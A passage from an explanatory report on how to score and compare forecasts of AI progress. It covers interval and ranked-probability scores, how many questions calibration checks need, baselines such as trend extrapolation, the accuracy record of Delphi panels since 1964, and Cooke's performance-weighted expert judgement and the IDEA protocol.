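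The interval score penalizes a forecast range for its width and for missing the outcome. If an AI system first passes some test in 2030, a forecaster whose range was 2028 to 2034 gets 6 penalty points for width. Another whose range was 2031 to 2033 gets 2 for width and 4 for missing by a year, so the two tie. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts per method, Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of drawing 95% ranges. All three produced ranges that contained almost exactly 95% of outcomes, but their interval scores clearly differed, and the method with the narrowest ranges on average did not have the best score.

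Ranges with good overall coverage can also fail when accuracy matters most. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), a study of tropical cyclones, produced 90% ranges that contained about 92% of wind speeds. For storms that were strengthening rapidly, the ranges from every method it tested contained less than 90%. Forecasts of AI progress could likewise have ranges that work in ordinary years and fail when progress speeds up, so an analyst should check sudden jumps separately.

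If a forecaster supplies a whole probability curve, an analyst can treat it as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the event will have happened by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores across all possible dates. It gives partial credit for being close, so if the event happens in 2030, a forecaster who put most of their probability on 2029 scores better than one who put most of it on 2040. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome, which depends only on how much probability the forecaster placed around that date.

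Scoring date forecasts only on milestones that have already happened would make almost any forecaster's predictions look too late. In 2027, for example, only those milestones will have known dates, and they will tend to be the ones that came early. Paleka and colleagues found a related flaw in a set of past questions that researchers had used to test AI forecasters. At least 3.8% of the questions, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, could be in the set only because the event had already occurred. Evaluators can avoid this bias by including every question and checking whether each milestone had happened by the dates the forecaster gave. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave each of 20 milestones a 25% chance of happening by a date that has since passed, about five should have happened by their dates, and the 15 that had not would also count as evidence.

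These measures don't apply directly to most Delphi reports, which usually give the spread of the panel's answers rather than each expert's own uncertainty. An analyst can count how often outcomes fall inside that spread but has no reason to expect half of them to, especially after several rounds of feedback have narrowed it.

*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) used US surveys in which forecasters gave both a single figure and a set of probabilities for inflation and output growth. The spread of the single figures tended to understate the uncertainty in the probabilities, especially over short horizons. These surveys had no rounds of feedback, and feedback would probably widen the gap. Anyone commissioning a Delphi study can avoid the problem by asking each panellist for quartiles in every round and publishing them.

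### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster has given a 70% chance to each of 20 unrelated events. Perfect calibration would mean that 14 happen on average, but chance moves the number around. The standard error of the observed frequency is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. Anything within two standard errors, from 10 events to 18, is consistent with good calibration. Cutting the standard error to 5 points takes 84 forecasts, and cutting it to 2 points takes 525. Those are the numbers for a single level of probability, and a full check also needs forecasts at 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. Date ranges are no easier. Out of 20 well-calibrated middle ranges, between 6 and 14 will usually contain the outcome.

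By this standard, the ten-event example above is not evidence of overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives five events an 80% chance will see three or fewer happen about a quarter of the time. Merkle and Hartman warn that small groups of events also bias the miscalibration figure upward. With five events at 80% and five at 20%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average miscalibration of 0.032 by chance alone, which is most of the 0.04 in the example.

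These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, but one new model can settle many benchmark questions at once. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would carry as much information about the average:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the typical correlation between their outcomes. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of questions is 3, and the standard error for the 70% forecasts rises from 10 points to about 26. Going from 20 questions to 100 only raises the effective number to 3.3. Questions from other years or on other subjects can add much more information than further benchmarks of the same sort in the same year, which add almost none.

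Published counts can therefore make a record look longer than it is. Karger and colleagues gave human forecasters 200 questions but had more than 200 forecasts to score, because many questions covered several dates for one data series and they counted each date separately. ForecastBench spreads its questions over many subjects, which reduces the problem. The cyclone study dealt with dependence by keeping all of a storm's readings together when it tested its ranges. Analysts of AI forecasts could likewise group questions by the model release or trend that settled them, then calculate the margin of error from the groups.

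Dependence between questions also distorts rankings. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, before the 2024 US election, assumes that one party will win and answers every question about 2025 on that basis. If the guess is right, that person will probably beat a careful rival who weighed both possibilities. In an AI tournament, someone who assumed very fast progress in every answer would look highly skilled after one fast year, and a client couldn't yet tell whether the result came from insight or one lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new outcomes.

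### Comparing people who answered different questions

Raw Brier scores, where lower is better, are comparable only if everyone answered the same questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate will average 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance and 0.25 on events with a 50% chance, so anyone can get a low score by choosing safe questions. The usual correction is to compare each forecast with others' forecasts on the same question. Suppose Ana scores 0.04 on easy questions where the crowd averages 0.05, and Ben scores 0.20 on hard ones where the crowd averages 0.24. Ana's raw score is much better, but Ben beat the crowd by 0.04 and Ana by only 0.01.

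Metaculus' Peer score works this way, using logarithmic scores. Scoring should also account for when a forecast was made, because a question becomes easier as its deadline approaches. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts other people had made just before it, so a late entrant gets no credit for news that everybody had seen.

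ForecastBench has to compare AI models released months apart, which may have no questions in common, so it adjusts their scores for question difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the method, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the raw score. For questions from prediction markets, the estimate is the market's own Brier score. For the rest, a statistical model uses all the scores to estimate question difficulty and forecaster skill together.

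This method is only as reliable as the shared questions that link the forecasters. The human superforecasters took part in July 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so they had no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two depends entirely on other models that shared questions with both. Any score measured against a crowd also depends on who is in the crowd. Ben's 0.04 would mean less if the people answering the hard questions were mostly beginners. Giving an expert panel and a tournament the same questions on the same day is a safer way to compare them.

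### "No change" and trend extrapolation

A forecaster can beat a crowd, and certainly a constant 50%, without being worth paying for. The remaining comparison is with a rule that costs nothing. The simplest such rule is "no change", which assumes that the latest value will still hold at the deadline. Trend extrapolation assumes that recent growth will continue. A skill score expresses the comparison as the share of the simple rule's error that the forecaster removed:

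skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / simple rule's error)

A skill score of zero means the forecasts are no better than the rule, and a negative score means they are worse. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench gives a skill of 68% against a constant forecast of 50%, but that rule is easy to beat.

In a fast-moving field such as AI, the choice of baseline can determine whether a panel appears skilled. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best score on a test rose from 10% to 40% last year. A panel forecasts 60% for the end of this year, and the result is 75%, an error of 15 points. Assuming no change would have given a forecast of 40%, an error of 35 points, so the panel's skill against that baseline is 57%. Assuming another 30-point rise would have given 70%, an error of 5 points. The panel's error is three times as large, so its skill against this second baseline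 is −200%. A report that gave only the first comparison would make the panel look good, even though extending last year's trend would have been more accurate.

Extrapolating a trend still requires choosing a scale. In the example, the odds of solving a problem rose sixfold, from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 3. Another sixfold rise would give 4 to 1, or 80%, where the straight line gave 70%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds faced the same choice in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, which introduced the Brier Index. The index subtracts the square root of the Brier score from one, giving a scale from 0% to 100%. A straight line through the best AI models' Brier scores reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027, while a line through the same data on the new scale reached it in May 2027. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence for preferring either line.

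Two months makes little difference there, but an organiser who can choose the scale and starting date after seeing the results can make the simple rule look good or bad. The organiser therefore has to write the rule down before the forecasts come in. For a yes-or-no question, the rule must also produce a probability, which the organiser can get by applying it to earlier years and measuring its errors. If a straight line predicts 70% and past lines have often been off by 15 points either way, the rule should give a substantial chance of reaching 75%. A panel that puts that chance at 5% or 95% is claiming to know something the trend does not show. The XPT's organisers compared their forecasters with simple rules of this kind, and the results depended heavily on the subject.

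## Running a Delphi study, and how past Delphi forecasts turned out

Delphi panels have been predicting when future technologies will arrive since the early 1960s, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. The best-known early study is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). It is also a good guide to the procedure, because they printed their questionnaires and explained what they did between rounds. Helmer had helped devise the method at RAND a decade earlier, and Gordon was a consultant there.

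### The 1964 study, round by round

Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one of the four questionnaires, which went out roughly two months apart. Of the 82, 35 worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants, so about half the respondents had ties to the organisation running the study. Each panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round. Some members dropped out, others joined late, and volunteers from one panel sometimes answered another's questions.

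Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend choosing experts whose knowledge covers different parts of the problem. There is little evidence for the usual panel size of 5 to 20. Two experiments, one comparing groups of 5 to 11 people and the other groups of 3 to 11, found no clear difference in accuracy. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more. In an experiment with computing company staff and naval personnel, each group became more accurate over the rounds on factual questions from its own field and less accurate on questions from outside it. A panel on when AI will take over most office work would therefore need both machine-learning researchers and people who know how offices adopt software.

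In the first, open-ended questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, then merged the replies into 49 items. Most later studies start with fixed questions, which saves work but limits panels to forecasting what the organisers thought to ask about.

In the second round, panellists spread their probability for each item over a series of periods, the last of which was "later than 2013". Gordon and Helmer used each person's answers to work out the year by which the item had a 50% chance of happening. For the popular use of drugs to control personality, the median of these years was 2050. Because the last period had no end date, that figure shows little more than that at least half the panel expected such use after 2013.

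Gordon and Helmer decided that 10 of the 49 items already had a reasonable consensus. They reported this consensus to the panel and invited objections. They pursued 17 of the other 39 items and dropped the rest. They suspected that panellists had understood the drugs item differently, so they reworded it. They also asked directly for the years in which the probability would reach 50% and 90%, and asked anyone whose 50% year was unusually early or late to explain why.

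For the last round, they changed the wording again and told the panel that the majority expected the drugs by 2000. They also included the minority's argument that the drugs would take 50 years or more, because research had barely begun and the public would react badly.

| Questionnaire | Wording of the item | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Popular use of personality control drugs | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
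| Third | Widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| Fourth | The same, but excluding alcohol and specifying changes in personality characteristics | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The range narrowed almost entirely because late answers became earlier. The only argument that Gordon and Helmer circulated in the last round was for a late date, so it can't explain the shift. The announced majority view may have pulled people towards it, the new wording may have described something easier to achieve, or different people may have answered. With about 15 respondents, replacing three or four can move a quartile by decades. Gordon and Helmer guessed that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, and were even less sure what had moved the median. They would have needed a second panel, given the same wording but no feedback,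 to find out.

Events between rounds can also change estimates. The war panel estimated the chance of a major war in June 1963 and again in January 1964. Nobody who answered both times raised their ten-year estimate, and Gordon and Helmer thought this was probably because of events in those seven months. A Delphi study of AI that takes seven months will usually span several major model releases, so its organisers should record what came out between rounds before attributing any change in the estimates to the discussion.

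Across all the repeated questions in four of the panels, the range covering the middle half of answers typically narrowed to five-eighths of its initial width. This slightly overstates how well the method reduced disagreement, because Gordon and Helmer had dropped some of the less important questions on which people disagreed most. The final ranges were still wide. For an event with a median date 36 years away, the middle half of answers ran on average from 24 to 60 years away.

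Gordon and Helmer stopped after the fourth questionnaire. Rowe and Wright advise stopping once answers are stable, even if panellists still disagree, and suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough. The experiments behind this advice conflict. In one, accuracy improved up to the fourth round, while in another it improved up to the third and then declined. Panellists also drop out when there are extra rounds, and pressing for agreement discards information if the remaining differences rest on good reasons.

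### What became of the automation forecasts

Several of the automation panel's forecasts were about what would now be called AI. Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of median date but stated only some of the dates, so the median for each undated item falls between the stated dates before and after it.

| Forecast | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–79 | About right; card networks introduced electronic authorisation in the 1970s |
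| Automated office work displacing 25% of the workforce | 1974–79 | Not by then; US office employment was still growing |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Mid-2010s |
| Widespread robot services, including household work and refuse collection | 1979–90 | Not by then; robot vacuum cleaners sold widely from the 2000s |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (middle half 1984–2000) | Not before the 2020s |
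| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | No automated highways; driverless taxis in some cities in the 2020s |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | 2010 (middle half 1985–2600) | Not yet |

The science panel expected automatic translators even sooner, between 1971 and 1975. But in the year of the study, See (1964) quoted the critic Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who considered high-quality automatic translation an unreasonable goal because translators often rely on knowledge of the world as well as of language. Two years later, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged skilled human translators much better than machines (Nelson, 1967) and was too sceptical to recommend spending on further research. Bar-Hillel's objection held for about fifty years, until neural networks trained on huge collections of text began to produce fluent translations.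 A panel's median forecast does not show an argument like his, even if a panellist makes it.

RAND's informal review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), counts automated translators among the predictions that came true. The translation forecast was a success only if its date is ignored. It had come true by 2020, but a company that had planned in 1964 to replace its translators by 1975 would have been badly misled.

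The IQ item shows how forecasts can become less accurate as their range narrows. The first version was about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and answers ranged as far as "never". When the item was reworded as an IQ test, the median answer was 1995 and the middle half of answers ran from 1985 to 2025. After another round, and a note explaining that "comprehend" meant being able to answer printed questions in English, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. Computers that could read such a test and answer it in ordinary English arrived with the language models of the 2020s. The earlier range extended into that decade, but the final range ended more than 20 years too early.

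Population forecasts are the easiest to compare with a simple rule, because they were numbers for stated years. The panel forecast 5.1 billion people for 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Continuing the growth rate of the early 1960s, roughly 2% a year, would have given about 6.4 billion, an error less than a third as large. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's entire middle range lay below the extrapolated curve. They wondered whether the forecast would have stayed so optimistic if the panel had spent another round or two examining its reasons.

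### When feedback helps and when it produces conformity

Feedback should improve a forecast when the people who know least change their answers the most. In an invented example, an AI system will first pass some test in 2030. Three well-informed panellists say 2028, 2030 and 2032, and four less informed ones say 2036, 2040, 2046 and 2050. The facilitator announces the median, 2036. The table shows four possible results, where the middle half runs from the second to the sixth of the seven answers.

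| What happens after feedback | Median | Average | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 2036 | 2037 | 2030–2046 |
| The less informed go halfway to the median | 2036 | 2035 | 2030–2041 |
| Everyone goes halfway to the median | 2036 | 2037 | 2033–2041 |
| The less informed hear the reasons for 2030 and go halfway there | 2033 | 2034 | 2030–2038 |

When panellists see only the median and move towards it, the median doesn't change. The average improves if the well-informed keep their answers, but most of that gain disappears if they move too. The median can improve only if some panellists cross it, and they need a reason to do so. The last two rows both have ranges of eight years, but in the third row every panellist's answer is now later than the true date, so a narrower range alone doesn't show whether panellists were persuaded or just conformed.

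A large survey by the Japanese institute NISTEP is at least consistent with respondents moving their answers towards the announced middle of the group's answers. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* compares answers before and after a repeat round. The range narrowed to around five years on about half the topics, but the median moved on only about a fifth, generally to a date two or three years later.

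RAND's laboratory tests on factual questions offered some support for the more hopeful account. How far people moved depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the group's median. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, then tested short-range predictions with eight groups of about 20 students and graduates. Delphi worked at least as well on these as on factual questions. Both kinds of test provide little evidence about forecasts 20 years ahead, because there may be nobody in the group who is well informed about them.

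What panellists see between rounds seems to matter a great deal. Rowe and Wright (1996) studied why individual panellists change their judgements by comparing three groups. One saw the others' reasons but no averages, one saw averages but no reasons, and one answered again without seeing either. According to their 2001 review, the people who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but when they did, they tended to become more accurate. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to make them more accurate. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend circulating reasons from everyone on the panel, along with the average. People who give the same date may have different reasons for it. The classical procedure misses these differences because it asks only those with extreme answers to explain themselves.

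*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), an earlier review by the same researchers, counts the published comparisons. Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of people who never interacted in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. However, the margin over a plain average was modest, and many of the studies used students with simplified procedures. In some other experiments, control groups that answered again without seeing any feedback did as well as Delphi groups or better. Part of Delphi's advantage over a single survey may therefore come from having people reconsider their answers, which takes much less work than running a feedback process.

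### Sackman's critique and the replies

Harold Sackman of RAND criticised Delphi in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a report for the US Air Force, and then in a book, *Delphi Critique* (1975). After examining about 150 studies, he urged governments and companies to stop using the method until someone had validated it scientifically. He argued that Delphi reports rarely tied their answers to anything checkable, that vague questions drew snap judgements, and that the reported consensus came from group suggestion. He also objected to anonymity. In his view it left nobody accountable, because the director only reports what the experts said, the experts are nameless, and the client can claim to have taken the best advice available.

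Sackman claimed that experts forecast no better than other informed people. For several years he asked graduate students to put the 1964 automation and science items in order of expected arrival. The median correlation between their order and the experts' was about 0.7. Sackman did not present this as a rigorous experiment. The comparison is weak because the students answered about six years after the experts, and the items were not in random order. If the list was ordered like the published one, from earliest to latest, the students had a strong hint. Agreement about order also does not show whether either group had the dates right.

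He had better evidence from studies that checked forecasts against outcomes. In a 1950 experiment with 26 people and 152 social and technological events, the better-informed half were right 56% of the time and the others 50%, a difference that could have been chance. In a 1966 study of economic forecasts, the forecasters' confidence had no significant relationship with their accuracy. This is a particular problem for Delphi, because feedback works best when the less informed panellists realise they are less informed and change their answers. It also counts against Gordon and Helmer's suggestion that panellists rate their own competence on each question. But small studies like these could easily miss a real advantage for experts, and expertise may help less in forecasting short-term economic indicators than in, say, judging whether a new way of training AI models will work.

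Helmer called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975. Gordon and Helmer had already given a more substantial defence in 1964. They admitted that their questions were often ambiguous and their panels unstable, but argued that the same objections apply with more force to less systematic ways of using expert judgement. Sackman explicitly did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, so his evidence could not show that any of them was better. The comparisons that Rowe and Wright later collected suggest that an ordinary committee meeting would probably do worse than Delphi.

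The complaint about checking answers has held up better. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, still noted that there were few validation studies and that these often left out important details about their methods.

### The long-run record in Japan and elsewhere

The largest check on long-range Delphi forecasts comes from Japan. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports on NISTEP's assessment of five national surveys from 1971 to 1992, covering 4,320 topics. Expert panels judged whether each topic had been fully realised, partly realised or not realised. About 70% of the topics were at least partly realised. Information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did poorly.

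That 70% does not measure calibration. NISTEP did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it is often difficult to say exactly when something was realised. The experts had also chosen topics they thought worth forecasting, so a high success rate was likely from the start, and nobody measured how many topics a simple rule would have got right. The share of topics fully realised is higher for older surveys, but roughly 30% remain unrealised even from the oldest.

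Some of these forecasts failed because a better technology overtook the predicted one. Respondents to the 1992 survey expected an international network of digital telephone lines, known as ISDN, to reach almost every country by 2004, but other technology made it unnecessary. Assessors attributed about 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys to rival technologies. Questions about particular AI techniques run the same risk, which is a good reason to ask what a system will be able to do instead of how it will work.

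Other predicted dates kept moving later, as happened in each survey that asked about preventing the spread of cancer within the body. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would be possible in 2015, but soon after they answered, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Yokoo sees this as a weakness of the method, since a median can hide the minority who expect a breakthrough.

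The 70% also depends on a generous standard of success. NISTEP's assessors counted a forecast as successful if it had at least partly come true by the time they checked, however late. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 70 of 100 forecasts meet that standard, 50 of them come true in full, and 25 of those do so close to the predicted date. The success rate is then 70% by NISTEP's standard, but 25% if both the date and the full description have to be right. The 1964 translation forecast would count as a success only by NISTEP's standard.

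A smaller, less favorable review, *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), revisited the forecasts from a 1969 Delphi study with its contributors. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assesses the expert estimates from Britain's national exercise, and *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* covers surveys from many countries.

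Research on technology forecasts of all kinds suggests that experts need most help with dates. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, so a client cannot assume that every panel will be over-optimistic, as the 1964 automation panel was, and correct for it by adding ten years. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the data did not explain why. Mullins analysed 435 forecasts whose outcomes could be established and found that expert opinion did better than uninformed guessing but worse than trend analysis.

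Someone commissioning a Delphi study on AI could therefore give panellists the relevant trend lines at the start and ask them to justify any date that departs from the trend. If a panellist expects a slowdown because training data is running out, the others can then examine that argument in the next round. The organisers should also keep the first-round answers and score them alongside the final ones, because otherwise they can't tell whether the later rounds were worth paying for.

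## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Delphi feedback works best when the least informed panellists change their answers most, but neither the panellists nor the facilitator can be sure who is least informed. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to find out, which he called the classical model. Experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the questions the client cares about. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Governments and agencies have since used the model to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

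### From ten answers to a weight

For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, then out of ten test questions, an average of 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers should fall in the four ranges.

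Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures how far the actual counts differ from these with the formula

test statistic = 2*N* × sum over the four ranges of *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a range and *p* is the probability the expert gave that range. Suppose an overconfident expert's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six of the ten answers fall outside ranges meant to catch nine. The statistic is

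20 × [2 × 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.45)] = 20 × (1.075 − 0.324) ≈ 15.0

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. It is about 0.002 here, based on the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Higher scores are better, unlike with Brier scores.

Small differences between good scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) shows that with ten questions, the chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation and the best possible score is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, two experts give identical 5% and 95% values on every question and differ in only four medians, yet one scores 0.83 and the other 0.39.

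A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, regardless of whether the expert was right. It compares the expert's probabilities with a flat distribution over an interval slightly wider than the range of all the experts' answers. On a scale from 0% to 100%, an expert who answers 30%, 50% and 70% scores 0.55, while one who answers 40%, 50% and 60%, a range half as wide, scores 1.14.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The table shows the weights for three invented experts before any cut-off is applied.

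| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.415 | 47% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.468 | 53% |
| Carl | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Carl's ranges are the narrowest, but that adds little to his weight. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores differ only by small multiples, so information mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are all reasonably calibrated.

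The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities using these weights. Analysts usually try different cut-offs and keep whichever gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions, which can leave very few experts with any weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies, and in 12 of them the best-scoring combination was the answers of the panel's best expert alone.

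### Do the weights improve forecasts?

Test questions are useful only if experts differ in skill. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom had calibration scores below 0.05. To test whether luck could explain the differences between experts, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each question among imaginary experts, 1,000 times per study. A few consistently good experts raise a real panel's average calibration score, and shuffling breaks up their records. The real average exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if there were no lasting differences in skill.

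Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, from 2006 to early 2015, had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Weighted panels outscored equal-weight panels in 32 of them. This in-sample comparison favours weighting because it used the same questions to set the weights and to score the panels. The outcomes of the questions clients asked are rarely known, so researchers have instead set weights using some of the test questions and checked them on the rest.

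In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) called for such out-of-sample checks. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Weighting had an advantage small enough to be due to chance. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) argued that this procedure is biased, because removing a question raises the weight of experts who got it wrong.

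Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert says heads has an 80% chance and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record to use as a test, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%. The bias is real, but the example also shows how unstable the weights can be. Colson and Cooke note that dropping a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

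Cooke instead split the questions in each of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tried every possible split. Colson and Cooke settled on using 80% of the questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, averaging the results over all such splits.

| Analysis | How it tested the weights | Weighted panel did better in |
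|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One question removed at a time, 14 studies | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke | Each half predicts the other, 13 studies | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split, 62 studies | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% to set weights, 20% to test, 33 studies | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | The same, with more recent studies added | 42 of 49 |

If weighting made no difference, the probability of a result at least as good as 20 out of 26 would be about 0.005, not the 0.0012 that Cooke printed, and for 26 out of 33 it would be about 0.001. Several rows share studies, and Cooke is an author of three of the analyses. Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage for weighting in 28 studies but not when they extended the analysis to 40. Still, the larger analyses all favour weighting, and 42 out of 49 would be unlikely by chance.

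The advantage is much smaller out of sample, however, and comes from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. In Colson and Cooke's studies, the weighted panels' combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times the equal-weight score in sample and 1.4 times out of sample. Across the 49 studies, the average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43 for weighted panels and 0.54 for equal-weight ones. Cooke and colleagues consider that loss modest, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. They think the narrower ranges more than make up for it, though a client who mainly worries about ranges being too narrow might disagree.

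Weighting also improved central estimates only modestly. Over 570 test questions, the typical error of the plain average of the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted combination, and 1.46 times that of the median of an equal-weight combination of the experts' full ranges. Equal weighting therefore produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting (1.65/1.46), even in sample. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining those instead of single figures, which takes far less work than writing test questions.

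Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to answer each question honestly, and with ten questions it may not. An expert who expects all ten answers to fall inside their 5% to 95% ranges, five on each side of the median, would expect a calibration score of 0.55. They could raise it to 0.83 by setting one range far too high and another far too low. Under Cooke's scoring, honesty is the best strategy only over a long run of questions.

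Cooke replied that scoring each answer separately is worse. In Cooke's example, two forecasters each give a probability of rain for each of 1,000 days, using the same spread of probabilities from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as stated, while for the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, which Cooke sees as a flaw in the Brier score. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster, whose forecasts perfectly separate rainy days from dry ones, and a client could correct the stated probabilities once the pattern was clear.

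### The IDEA protocol

Cooke's method doesn't require experts to talk to one another. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion between two private estimates:

1. Each expert researches the question and answers alone. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then their best estimate, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the other two.
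2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and the experts discuss their reasons and what the question means, online or in person.
3. Each expert gives a second estimate, anonymously.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, with equal weights or with weights such as Cooke's.

Unlike classical Delphi, IDEA lets panellists question one another directly, which helps when they have understood the wording differently. They are not asked to agree.

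*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) reports on a four-year test in the IARPA contest that the Good Judgment Project won. The 150 participants were in groups of about ten, and each answered between one and 96 of the 155 questions on world events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a given date. Most participants who changed their forecasts after discussion became more accurate, and their ranges narrowed. People who commented and shared sources more often also had better Brier scores.

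None of this proves that discussion was the cause. No group answered twice without discussing, and in some Delphi experiments people improved just by reconsidering their answers. The more active participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

From the third year, the organisers put the previous year's best performers in a separate group without telling them. That group beat the others in both years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Applying Cooke's weights within the group in 2013–14 improved its score slightly, but this gain was also not significant and was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. Among participants who had answered at least 20 questions, the width of their ranges had no statistically significant relationship with their accuracy, so their confidence was no substitute for testing them.

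### Choosing test questions about AI

The 33 studies that Cooke lists for 2006 to 2015 cover subjects such as volcanoes, childhood obesity, airport safety and invasive carp in Lake Erie, and none is about AI. A panel on AI would therefore need new test questions, and it could not assume that the results from those fields apply.

Hanea and Nane rank test questions by how close they are to the client's subject and by whether the answer already exists. The table gives invented examples for a client who wants to know, in December 2026, what share of paid software work AI will do unsupervised in 2032.

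| | Answer arrives after the panel | Answer exists, but panellists haven't seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable: how many of 200 newly collected software jobs will the best public model complete in March 2027? | Reasonable: how many did a named current model complete in the organisers' own unpublished trial? |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonable: what revenue will Anthropic report for the first quarter of 2027? | Last resort: what share of firms in an unpublished 2025 survey used AI to answer customers? |

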